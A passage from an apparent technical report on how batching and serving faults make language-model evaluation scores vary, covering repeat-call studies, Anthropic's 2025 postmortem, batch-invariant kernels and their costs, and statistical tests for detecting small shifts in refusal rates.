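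The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy in ten runs reached 15 percentage points. The table shows six of the 40 combinations of model and task with worked examples.

| Model and task | Median accuracy | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in some runs, wrong in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 98.8% | 46.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, public relations | 69.1% | 82.7% | 87.3% | 10.0% |
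| Llama-3-70B, European history | 50.3% | 22.4% | 73.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, college mathematics | 22.5% | 0% | 22.0% | 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 31.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 72.0% |

The last column accounts for the paper's reported gap of up to 70 percent between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best case counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. The gap is therefore the share of questions with mixed results, not a difference between two runs.

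Even the 15-point gap is roughly what noise would produce on such small tests. On the 100 college mathematics questions, Mixtral got 3 right every time, 25 wrong every time and the other 72 right in about 40 percent of runs. If those 72 results vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is at most

√(72 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 4.2 questions.

The highest and lowest of ten such scores would typically be about 13 points apart. On a test of 10,000 equally unstable items, they would be only 1.3 points apart.

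The calculation assumes that answers change independently, but they might change together if some runs went to a different kind of server. Atil and colleagues report that scores from 20 further runs didn't follow a normal distribution (p < 10⁻⁹), which could be a sign of such dependence, but the test was probably set up incorrectly. Twenty scores can't produce a p-value that small when compared with a normal curve that has the same mean and spread.

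Some of the variation may also come from scoring. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on one task without worked examples, the preprint lists identical text for 97.2 percent of questions but identical answers for only 95.6 percent. The two figures can't both be right if the scoring software always extracts the same answer from identical text.

Two further tests suggest that batching may cause the variation, but neither isolates its effect. When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPU without the usual serving optimisations, its output was the same every time. However, this run also differed from Together AI's service in hardware and software. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI varied less than the standard one, perhaps because no other customer's requests could share its batches, though Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that fine-tuning can itself make near-ties rarer.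 Atil and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about the reason, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that accuracy fluctuates "purely" because of how providers implement their models.

### Other repeat-call studies

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express the variation in a hosted model's answers as a temperature. They sent 200 questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano through Microsoft Azure, 100 times each at temperature 0, with answers limited to 32 tokens. They then ran small local models at a range of temperatures to find the temperature at which each model's answers repeated about as often as gpt-4.1-nano's. The closest match was 0.05 for one local model and 0.10 for another.

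Such low temperatures affect only near-ties. If the gap between the top two logits is g, sampling at temperature T picks the second token with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

At T = 0.05, the chance of choosing the lower-scoring of two tokens is 7.6 percent for a gap of 0.125 and 0.005 percent for a gap of 0.5. The result is therefore consistent with rounding but doesn't prove that rounding is the cause. On 30 of the questions, the average estimate was 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.015 for Grok 3 Mini. Claude Sonnet 4, accessed through Amazon Bedrock, gave identical answers all 100 times, though answers this short have few chances to diverge.

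*Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a 2026 preprint covering eight models and five API providers, reports that hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1 percent of the time with greedy decoding and fixed seeds, compared with 95.6 percent for local models. According to a later paper by Suzuki, the hosted figure averages only the two models that did every task.

Evaluators who use a routing service have even less control, because the service can send identical requests to different hosting companies. Higton, Tucker and Barrie used one such service, OpenRouter, to classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, with eight models and 33 hosting companies. They conclude that choosing an open model and setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make the labels reproducible.

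Two smaller studies found steady average scores. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. Its success rate stayed near 96 percent, although the number of valid test cases changed for ten requirements. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of server load. GPT-4.1 did the same data-analysis task over five days and responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. Its average performance was fairly stable, with no sign of a large load-related bias. However, the averages leave out failed runs, and the researchers couldn't see whether batch sizes had changed.

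### Current models without greedy decoding

The most recent of these studies, Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), also shows why the method has become less informative about batching. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days in October 2026. Each prompt asked whether a medical device's documents met a requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. The task is much like a grader's, but with far longer prompts. Suzuki's employer sells a competing system designed to give reproducible results.

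Labels changed on at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. The table gives the first day's results for six of them.

| Model and service | Temperature 0 | Prompts with a changed label | Prompts with any changed text | Chance that two runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Accepted | 4 of 70 | 31 of 70 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 of 70 | 2 of 70 | 0% |
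| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Ignored | 0 of 70 | 14 of 70 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rejected | 6 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Rejected | 11 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft Azure | Rejected | 18 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 13.7% |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. The OpenAI models and the newer Claude models sampled at their default settings, so differences between repeated calls to those models could come from either batching or ordinary sampling.

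The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that the service can matter as much as the model. The difference in changed text is far too large to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶), but the difference in labels could be (p = 0.125). The Claude model that was perfectly repeatable in Messina and Scotta's tests also ran on Bedrock. Bedrock may have used different hardware or had a steadier load, but this couldn't be checked in either study.

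Testing on a single day can also miss variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label five times in a row on both days, but between the days one label changed through one Google service and two changed through the other. A zero in the table is weak evidence of stability anyway, because five identical answers in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time if each run had a 45 percent chance of changing the label.

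Suzuki could switch batch invariance on and off only on a private server. There, with it off and eight senders at once, an open model changed its label on 5 of the 70 prompts. Batching can therefore cause about as much variation as some hosted models show, but this doesn't establish how much of the variation on hosted services comes from batching.

### Anthropic's three faults

The operator of a service can trace a change to its cause, as Anthropic did in its September 2025 postmortem on three faults.

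The first bug began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests until a routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had many bad answers and others had none. In an evaluation, this could degrade every turn of one agent task without affecting the next task.

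The second fault came from a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault, which depended on batch size as described earlier, was in top-k selection. This step finds the most probable next tokens before the server samples one. The model was spread over many chips, so an exact search required coordinating data between them. Anthropic used a faster approximate search that was supposed to risk missing only unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug could make it leave out the most probable token.

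This fault could make the model use a much worse token, whereas rounding only decides between tokens that are nearly tied. On questions the model normally gets right, such errors mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, so averaging more runs under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

The fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed one time and fail the next. The behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after the search, and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Engineers replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

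Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed the three faults. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bad token needn't lead to a wrong final answer. The small share of affected requests would also have made detection harder. Suppose one in ten misrouted requests gets a different label, always in the same direction. At the initial rate of 0.8 percent, a 10,000-item evaluation would have 80 misrouted requests and 8 changed labels, a shift of 0.08 percentage points. The standard error of a 40 percent refusal rate in that evaluation is 0.49 points. In the worst hour the shift would have been 1.6 points, large enough to notice, but only if someone had run the evaluation on the live service then. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on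 its production systems.

Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Outside evaluators didn't get the technical account until 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. That account gives the shares of traffic affected but no way to look up individual requests, so a laboratory that had tested Claude in August couldn't tell which of its results to discard.

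### Batch jobs and ordinary requests

Batch jobs can also support different features from ordinary requests. Anthropic's batch jobs accept almost any request that its ordinary endpoint does, but a few differences could change an evaluation score.

The most important limitation for refusal tests is that batch jobs don't support server-side fallback, which can retry a refused request. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of a laboratory's prompts and the fallback answers a quarter of those. Users of a product with fallback turned on would see a refusal rate of 30 percent, but a batch job would measure 40 percent. The laboratory could resubmit the refused requests itself, but it would have to reproduce the product's fallback rules.

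Batch jobs can also let a model write longer answers and take more steps. With an optional setting, Anthropic allows up to 300,000 output tokens per request on several models, compared with 128,000 on the ordinary endpoint, so an answer that would hit the ordinary limit could finish in a batch job. When a model uses Anthropic's own tools, it can run more steps in a batch job before it pauses and returns an unfinished turn. If the evaluator scores paused turns as failures instead of continuing them, the model would score higher in the batch job. Anthropic also limits the rate of web searches in batch jobs, but it retries delayed searches automatically, so the limit should mainly cause delays.

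An evaluator can avoid the output difference by leaving the longer limit off, and the fallback difference by testing a product that doesn't use fallback. Batch jobs may still run on different hardware or in larger inference batches, and customers can't see whether they do. None of the repeat-call studies above compared scores from the two endpoints, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't include such a comparison.

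## Tests of software that removes batch dependence

An evaluator who runs an open model on a private server can choose software that gives a request the same result in every batch. Such software usually replaces the server's kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

Thinking Machines had to change the three operations that add many numbers together. Normalisation was the easiest to change. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. This adds little time, because normalising a small batch is quick anyway.

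One test of matrix multiplication used a single compiled configuration, with a fixed tile size and no split-K, for every batch size. It was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the slowdown was largest for very small batches.

Attention is harder, because a kernel that never splits the KV cache can be very slow on a long text. Ordinary kernels divide the cache evenly into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. With 1,000 cached tokens, that might mean four pieces of 250 in a small batch and two of 500 in a larger one. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. The next token lengthens only the last piece, and idle cores can still process the pieces in parallel.

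The server also has to split long prompts at points that don't depend on the other prompts in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 prompt tokens at a time. An ordinary scheduler takes the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt determines where the second is split. If the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the split falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. SGLang's deterministic mode splits prompts only at multiples of 2,048, so it takes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

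### The measured price

Thinking Machines timed Qwen3-8B on one GPU as it answered 1,000 requests with 90 to 110 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 1.6 times as long as ordinary vLLM.

LMSYS measured a smaller slowdown in September 2025, with 256 requests to the same model on an H200 GPU. The table shows how much longer SGLang took in deterministic mode with each of three attention kernels.

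| Attention kernel | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 43% | 46% | 24% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Triton | 55% | 45% | 45% |

LMSYS compares its average slowdown of 34 percent for the first two kernels with Thinking Machines' 62 percent. The two tests used different servers and answer lengths, so the gap doesn't measure an improvement in the kernels. Better integration did help. With 16 requests at a time, SGLang's deterministic mode ran 2.8 times as fast when it launched its kernels as one recorded sequence (a CUDA graph) instead of one by one.

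An independent test gave similar results. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 percent when all the requests were available at the start, as they are in most evaluations. That makes each item 1.3 to 1.6 times as expensive. The slowdown is worse on a busy live service, because slower processing also lengthens the queue. At 18 requests per second, deterministic mode raised the median wait for a complete answer from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds.

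Gond and colleagues also timed Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication on one of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. Its peak speed was 63 percent below that of NVIDIA's library, whereas Thinking Machines reported a 20 percent loss. The whole server slows down less, probably because decoding spends much of its time reading memory, which takes no longer when multiplication is slower.

In the worked example of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, running 10,000 items at the largest batch size costs about $0.50. Batch-invariant kernels, at 1.6 times the cost, would raise the total to about $0.80. Running every request alone would cost $14.50.

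### vLLM and SGLang today

Support for batch-invariant kernels has widened since 2025. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an NVIDIA H100, H200, B100 or B200. By late November 2026, according to vLLM, the mode ran on Intel GPUs, three generations of AMD Instinct GPUs, and NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which include the older A100. vLLM also offers it on two of Huawei's Ascend processors. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss-120b, and dense and mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.

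vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. The project warns that the mode may reduce performance but doesn't give a figure. Its task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), includes a request for help with speed. It also lists prefix caching and speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check) as features still to add.

Early tests of vLLM's batch-invariant mode are a reason to check it before relying on it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the mode's first version on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. It didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model on which vLLM's developers had claimed success. A developer's blog post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a later failure. With the mode on, one of vLLM's tests sometimes got different outputs with and without speculative decoding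 on L4 GPUs, but passed on other hardware.

SGLang's deterministic mode at first supported only dense models on one or two GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes instructions for a mixture-of-experts model and lists attention kernels for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend hardware. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, SGLang may default to FlashInfer, which can't reuse the computation for a shared opening text in this mode. Triton is the better choice when all of an evaluation's prompts start with the same instructions.

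Both servers can also repeat sampled answers exactly. SGLang computes random numbers from a seed, adds them to the logits, and picks the token with the highest total. Because the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. In deterministic mode the seed is 42 unless the request sets another. An evaluator who requests 20 answers to each question without varying the seed will get the same answer 20 times, and may conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

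LMSYS's test suite is a good template for checking a particular installation. It runs one prompt at many batch sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and batches prompts that share openings of different lengths. In 50 trials with a shared opening of 2,048 tokens, SGLang with FlashInfer produced 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and one in deterministic mode.

### Checking tokens after ordinary decoding

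LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their results afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The server processes each prompt on its own, so other requests can't affect this phase.
2. It writes the next several dozen tokens with ordinary kernels in ordinary batches.
3. A verifier runs the same model over those tokens again, always in a pass of the same shape, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. This is quick because the tokens are already known, as in prefill.
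4. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the verifier's token at that point and discards the rest. It also replaces the KV cache for the tokens it keeps with the verifier's version, since small errors there could change later tokens.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU poorly, but checking many discards more work after a disagreement. On live chat requests, the server recomputed 7 percent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 percent when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches of several requests in one pass.

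When every request needed an exact result, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower in the other. It recomputed at most 11 percent of tokens. Its advantage is greater when few requests need exact results. When only one of eleven requests did, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent, while LLM-42 cut it by about 2 percent. LLM-42 is therefore more useful to a company testing a model on the servers its customers use than to an evaluator who has a private server and wants every item to be exact. LLM-42 also can't share cached text between requests, which adds a lot of computation to evaluations with long shared instructions.

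Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces the work by checking a token only when the top two candidates are close. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it had to check 18.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's decoding steps to restore identical answers. CoRun, as Bao and colleagues describe it, reduces the work by processing each prompt separately and padding every decoding batch to the same size, so that most ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order.

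### Higher precision

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test was too small to establish their claim that FP32 is a valid way to get deterministic results. They saw no flips at 32,640 positions, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 11,000 tokens. At that rate, 60 percent of 10,000-token reasoning answers would diverge. In Yuan and colleagues' FP32 runs, a few percent of the mathematics answers diverged.

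Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that FP32 doubles memory and computation. The increase in computing time can be much larger on an H100, for which NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOPS of ordinary FP32 arithmetic, about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak. In the worked example, FP32 would increase the time to process an 1,800-token prompt from 29 ms to 430 ms and reduce the number of sequences that fit in memory from 244 to 91. The whole item would cost about eight times as much as in 16 bits, or five times as much as with batch-invariant kernels.

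Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. The arithmetic still runs at FP32 speed, so prompt processing remains slow.

Higher precision has one advantage over batch-invariant kernels. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced differences between GPU types and GPU counts.

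### Fine-tuning for wider gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned it with the loss

L = L_CE + λ × max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)),

where L_CE is the usual training loss, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's two highest logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A token adds to the penalty only if the gap between its top two candidates is smaller than m. They set m to twice the size of a change that only one in a thousand batching errors exceeds.

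A small model fine-tuned with the penalty gave different answers at batch sizes 1 and 32 on 38.1 percent of GSM8K questions, compared with 53.8 percent for a model fine-tuned on the same data without it. But accuracy was also lower, at 33.1 percent compared with 35.9 percent. That is a poor trade for an evaluator, because batching usually changes the score on a test of this size by much less than the accuracy lost here.

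The method also can't guarantee identical answers. It makes near-ties rarer, but the remaining flips occurred at the same median gap (0.125) as before. Models trained on GSM8K showed no benefit on programming problems, and all the training experiments used models with at most 0.5 billion parameters.

A more basic objection is that fine-tuning produces a different model, so an evaluator measuring how often a released model refuses can't fine-tune it first. A developer could use the method before release, but would then have to check whether the penalty had also changed the model's refusals.

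### Acceptance tests for machine-written kernels

The usual tests for kernels written by AI agents accept a kernel if its output is close enough to a reference. These tests can therefore miss violations of batch invariance like those Bao and colleagues found in published kernels.

The proposed remedy, BIEvolve, adds two checks to the agent's work. The first searches the code for any way the batch size could affect a protected setting, such as the number of pieces in a split sum. The second runs the same input in batches of different sizes and checks that the results match bit for bit. If a kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again.

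Across three kernel-writing agents, the share of correct kernels that were also batch-invariant rose from 67.6 to 91.9 percent. The new kernels kept 91.8 percent of the original average speed-up. This is only a rough measure of how much batch invariance slows kernels, because each agent searched from scratch and one found slightly faster kernels than before. On tasks where the agent's original kernel had broken batch invariance, the new kernels kept 86 percent of the speed-up.

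On a separate pool of 200 kernels, reading the code caught 83 percent of the known violations, running the kernel caught 55 percent, and both together caught 92 percent. An evaluator who only compares a server's outputs at a few batch sizes is relying on the weaker check and could easily miss a problem.

### What each method guarantees

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software, so changing the number of GPUs can still change the answers. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and add their partial results together. The number of partial results depends on the number of GPUs. vLLM's batch-invariant mode fixes the order of this addition for a given number of GPUs.

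Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that this still lets results vary with the number of GPUs. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, they add numbers in one fixed tree, both within each GPU and between GPUs, so that the results are bit-for-bit identical for any number of GPUs.

| Method | Different batch sizes | Different GPU counts | Different GPU types |
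|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang modes | Identical on supported set-ups | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Fixed tree, with batch-invariant kernels | Identical | Identical | No guarantee |
| LLM-42 | Identical | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| FP32 and LayerCast | Far fewer differences | Far fewer differences | Far fewer differences |
| Margin fine-tuning | About a third fewer token flips | Not tested | Not tested |

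Some developers also want identical results from two programs. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) matches the kernels of a training program to those of the server, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates the same idea on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both are meant to make reinforcement learning more stable. A laboratory that evaluates a model inside its training program and again on a server could use the same technique to make the scores comparable.

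### One exact run or several ordinary ones

An exact run is repeatable but no more accurate than an ordinary run. With greedy decoding, if the model happens to refuse 14 of 20 near-tied prompts in an exact run, as it did in the solo run in the earlier example, it will refuse the same 14 every time. A second exact run therefore adds no information, whereas averaging ordinary runs in different batches would bring the count closer to ten.

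Batching noise is also a small part of the total error in a refusal rate. At the average flip rate in Kadadekar's Study B, 75 of the 10,000 labels would differ between two runs. If each is equally likely to flip either way, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the difference between the runs is √75, or 8.7 labels. This gives each run a batching error of about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from the choice of prompts. Removing the batching error would narrow the margin of error by less than 1 percent, while spending the same 60 percent extra on 6,000 new prompts would narrow it by 21 percent.

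Exact runs are worth the money when the evaluator wants to find a small change that affects only some items. Suppose a bug in the laboratory's upgraded evaluation software garbles a few prompts and turns ten refusals into answers. If the laboratory does exact runs before and after the upgrade, every item with an intact prompt gets the same answer both times, so the ten changes are easy to find. Ordinary runs would mix them with 75 random flips. The laboratory would need about three ordinary runs on each side of the upgrade before a shift of ten labels was twice the standard deviation of the difference, and it still would not know which ten items the bug had affected. An exact run costs as much as 1.6 ordinary ones, so exact runs are cheaper here. A single ordinary run on each side is enough to detect a shift of 18 labels or more.

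The grader also has to run with batch-invariant kernels, or its verdicts can still change between runs. The advantage of these kernels disappears when a change affects every item. A new system prompt or a newly trained version of the model usually shifts the logits by far more than rounding does, so the choice between nearly tied tokens can still change. Exactly repeatable runs therefore help little when comparing models.

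Software that removes batch dependence is more clearly useful for audits and debugging. A laboratory can save its model's answers at almost no cost, but an outside auditor who wants to confirm that the model produced them has to generate them again, and averaging can't help with that. A developer who wants to know why an agent failed at its thirtieth step can replay the first 29, provided the agent's tools also return the same results.

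### The mismatch with deployment

If users get the model through ordinary kernels, an evaluation that uses batch-invariant kernels tests a slightly different system from the one they use. For example, a model might always refuse a harmful prompt with batch-invariant kernels but refuse it in only 60 of 100 batches with ordinary kernels. The evaluation would record a refusal every time, but a user who tried a few times would probably get an answer. An evaluation run only in deterministic mode would also have missed the 22 flips in Kadadekar's Study D.

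The effect on the average refusal rate should be small, since only near-ties are affected. Bugs could make a much larger difference. Deterministic modes replace several kernels and turn off some optimisations, so an evaluation in such a mode may never run the code that is faulty in deployment. For example, Anthropic's approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes missed the best one at certain batch sizes, and an evaluation with an exact search would not have revealed this fault.

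A developer could remove the mismatch by also serving customers with batch-invariant kernels, but the 30 to 60 percent overhead would then apply to all traffic. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A laboratory that wants to know how a deployed model behaves should therefore run the main evaluation with the kernels its users get, and keep the deterministic mode for tracing individual differences. On a hosted service, only the provider can turn on such a mode.

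## How to design a test for batch effects

An evaluator who keeps a server's ordinary kernels needs a way to distinguish batch effects from other causes of score variation.

### Where the variance of a score comes from

A measured refusal rate of 40 percent could have been different if the evaluator had picked other items, if the model had sampled other answers, or if the server had run the requests under other conditions, such as another batch size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates item choice from sampling. Let x be an item's average score over many answers and σ² the variance of single answers around that average. With n items and K answers per item, the variance of the overall score is

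[ Var(x) + average σ² / K ] / n.

In Miller's example, the prompts' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. On the laboratory's 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.50 percentage points with one answer per prompt and 0.35 with four. It could not fall below 0.29, because more answers per prompt don't reduce the variance from the choice of prompts.

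Greedy decoding doesn't avoid this problem. At temperature 0 every item in the example scores 0 or 1, so Var(x) rises to 1/4 and the standard error stays at 0.50 however often the laboratory repeats the run. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar trade-off on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. Item choice caused most of the variance at temperature 0.2 and sampling caused most of it at 0.8, but the total variance was about the same.

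The running condition adds variance in two ways. Near-ties flip separately on each item, while a fault such as a wrong padding mask can push many items in the same direction. If the evaluator runs all n items under R conditions, with K answers per item in each, the variance of the average becomes

item choice / n + separate flips / (n × R) + shared shift / R + sampling / (n × R × K).

| Source of variance | More items | More answers per item | More running conditions |
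|---|---|---|---|
| Item choice | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Sampling of answers | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Running condition, separate flips | Reduces it | No effect | Reduces it |
| Running condition, shared shift | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

A larger test set can't correct a fault that affects all items alike. Wang makes the same point about random seeds. Averaging over items removes a seed's effect only if the seed acts on each item independently, and the seed used to train a model doesn't. Averaging over conditions can also hide a fault that appears at only one batch size, so the evaluator should look at the score for each condition before combining them.

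### The paired test

Most of the variance from item choice cancels when the same items run under both conditions. Suppose b items flip from refusal to answer when the batch size changes, c items flip the other way, and the remaining labels stay the same. The refusal rate then falls by

(b − c) / n,

with a standard error of

√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the items that flipped. If the batch size has no effect on the average, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The exact version calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for checking whether changing how a model runs has made the model worse.

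If 2,000 items give b = 9 and c = 3, the shift is 6/2,000, or 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17 points. Twelve fair coin tosses give at least nine heads in 299 of 4,096 possible sequences, or 7.3 percent. Batching could raise or lower accuracy, so the evaluator doubles this to get p = 0.15. (Kübler and colleagues don't double it, because they look only for losses of accuracy.) This is weak evidence of a shift. A split of 10 to 2 would have given p = 0.04.

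Comparing only the two refusal rates, as if they came from different items, would give a standard error of about 1.5 points at a refusal rate near 40 percent. That is nine times the standard error from comparing results item by item, and it is too large to detect a shift of 0.3 points.

McNemar's test checks whether flips go more in one direction than the other, not how common they are. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, one compressed version changed the score on 8.7 percent of items but left accuracy unchanged. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits changed a similar share, 9.0 percent, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which on 25,282 items was far too large a drop to be due to chance. To find out whether a setting also causes extra flips, an evaluator has to compare its flip rate with the rate between repeated runs with identical settings.

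### Prompts that appear more than once

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the flips are independent. They weren't independent in Kadadekar's Study B, which compared each prompt's results at several batch sizes with the same solo run. Suppose the 2,000 comparisons above come from 400 prompts at five batch sizes, and the 12 flips come from four prompts that each flip at three sizes. Three of these prompts flip towards answering and one towards refusing.

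The remedy is to treat each prompt's results as a group, or cluster. Miller gives a clustered standard error, which for rare flips is approximately

√[ sum over prompts of (flips one way − flips the other way)² ] / n.

Each of the four prompts contributes 3² = 9, so the standard error is √36/2,000, or 0.3 points instead of 0.17. The shift is now no larger than its standard error. With so few prompts, an exact test is safer. Counting each prompt once, it gives p = 0.63 for a split of 3 to 1.

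The same correction applies when different items share material, such as ten wordings of one harmful request. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error.

### How small a shift a test can detect

Batch effects are often much smaller than the uncertainty of the score. At Kadadekar's corrected flip rate of 0.16 percent, batching can move a score by at most 0.16 percentage points, and only if every flip goes the same way. A harmful-answer rate of 5 percent measured on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about 1 percentage point.

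The paired test can detect smaller shifts than that, but it has limits too. If a share f of the labels flips between two runs, the smallest shift that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, is roughly

2.8 × √(f / n).

This combines Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect with the variance f/n that Kübler and colleagues derive for the paired difference. A shift can't be larger than the flip rate, so a test can't reliably detect one if its minimum detectable effect is above that rate.

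| Share of labels that flip | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | None | None | 0.11 points |
| 0.75% | None | 0.54 points | 0.24 points |
| 1.7% | 1.6 points | 0.82 points | 0.37 points |

At a flip rate of 0.16 percent, the evaluator needs about 5,000 items even if all the flips go the same way, because the exact test requires at least six flips in one direction and none in the other.

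Choosing items that are likely to flip reduces the number of questions a test needs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times at temperature 0.3 on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. Leaving those out removed almost half of the questions but kept 89 percent of the flips that the 8-bit KV cache caused. In Rane's test of server settings (*Exact on Paper*, 2026), the tenth of items with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens accounted for 70 percent of the flips. A test set chosen this way is good for detecting a shift, but it overstates the flip rate and can't give the model's actual score.

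If no item flips, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true flip rate, p. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Rane saw no flips in 3,380 items with batch-invariant kernels, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.09 percent. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) use a stricter bound of about 3.7/n in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. Their bound is 0.15 percent for no flips in 2,400 items. If none of the laboratory's 10,000 prompts flipped, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.03 percent. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar requests a day would have 300 flips. If prompts repeat, n is the number of distinct prompts.

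### When small shifts matter

A small shift can decide the result when a model has to stay within a limit. If a laboratory allows harmful answers on at most 5 percent of 500 items, a model passes with 25 harmful answers and fails with 26. A flip rate of 0.16 percent changes about one label in 500, which is enough to reverse the result. But with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the evaluation couldn't distinguish 5.0 from 5.2 percent even without flips, so a result this close to the limit calls for more items.

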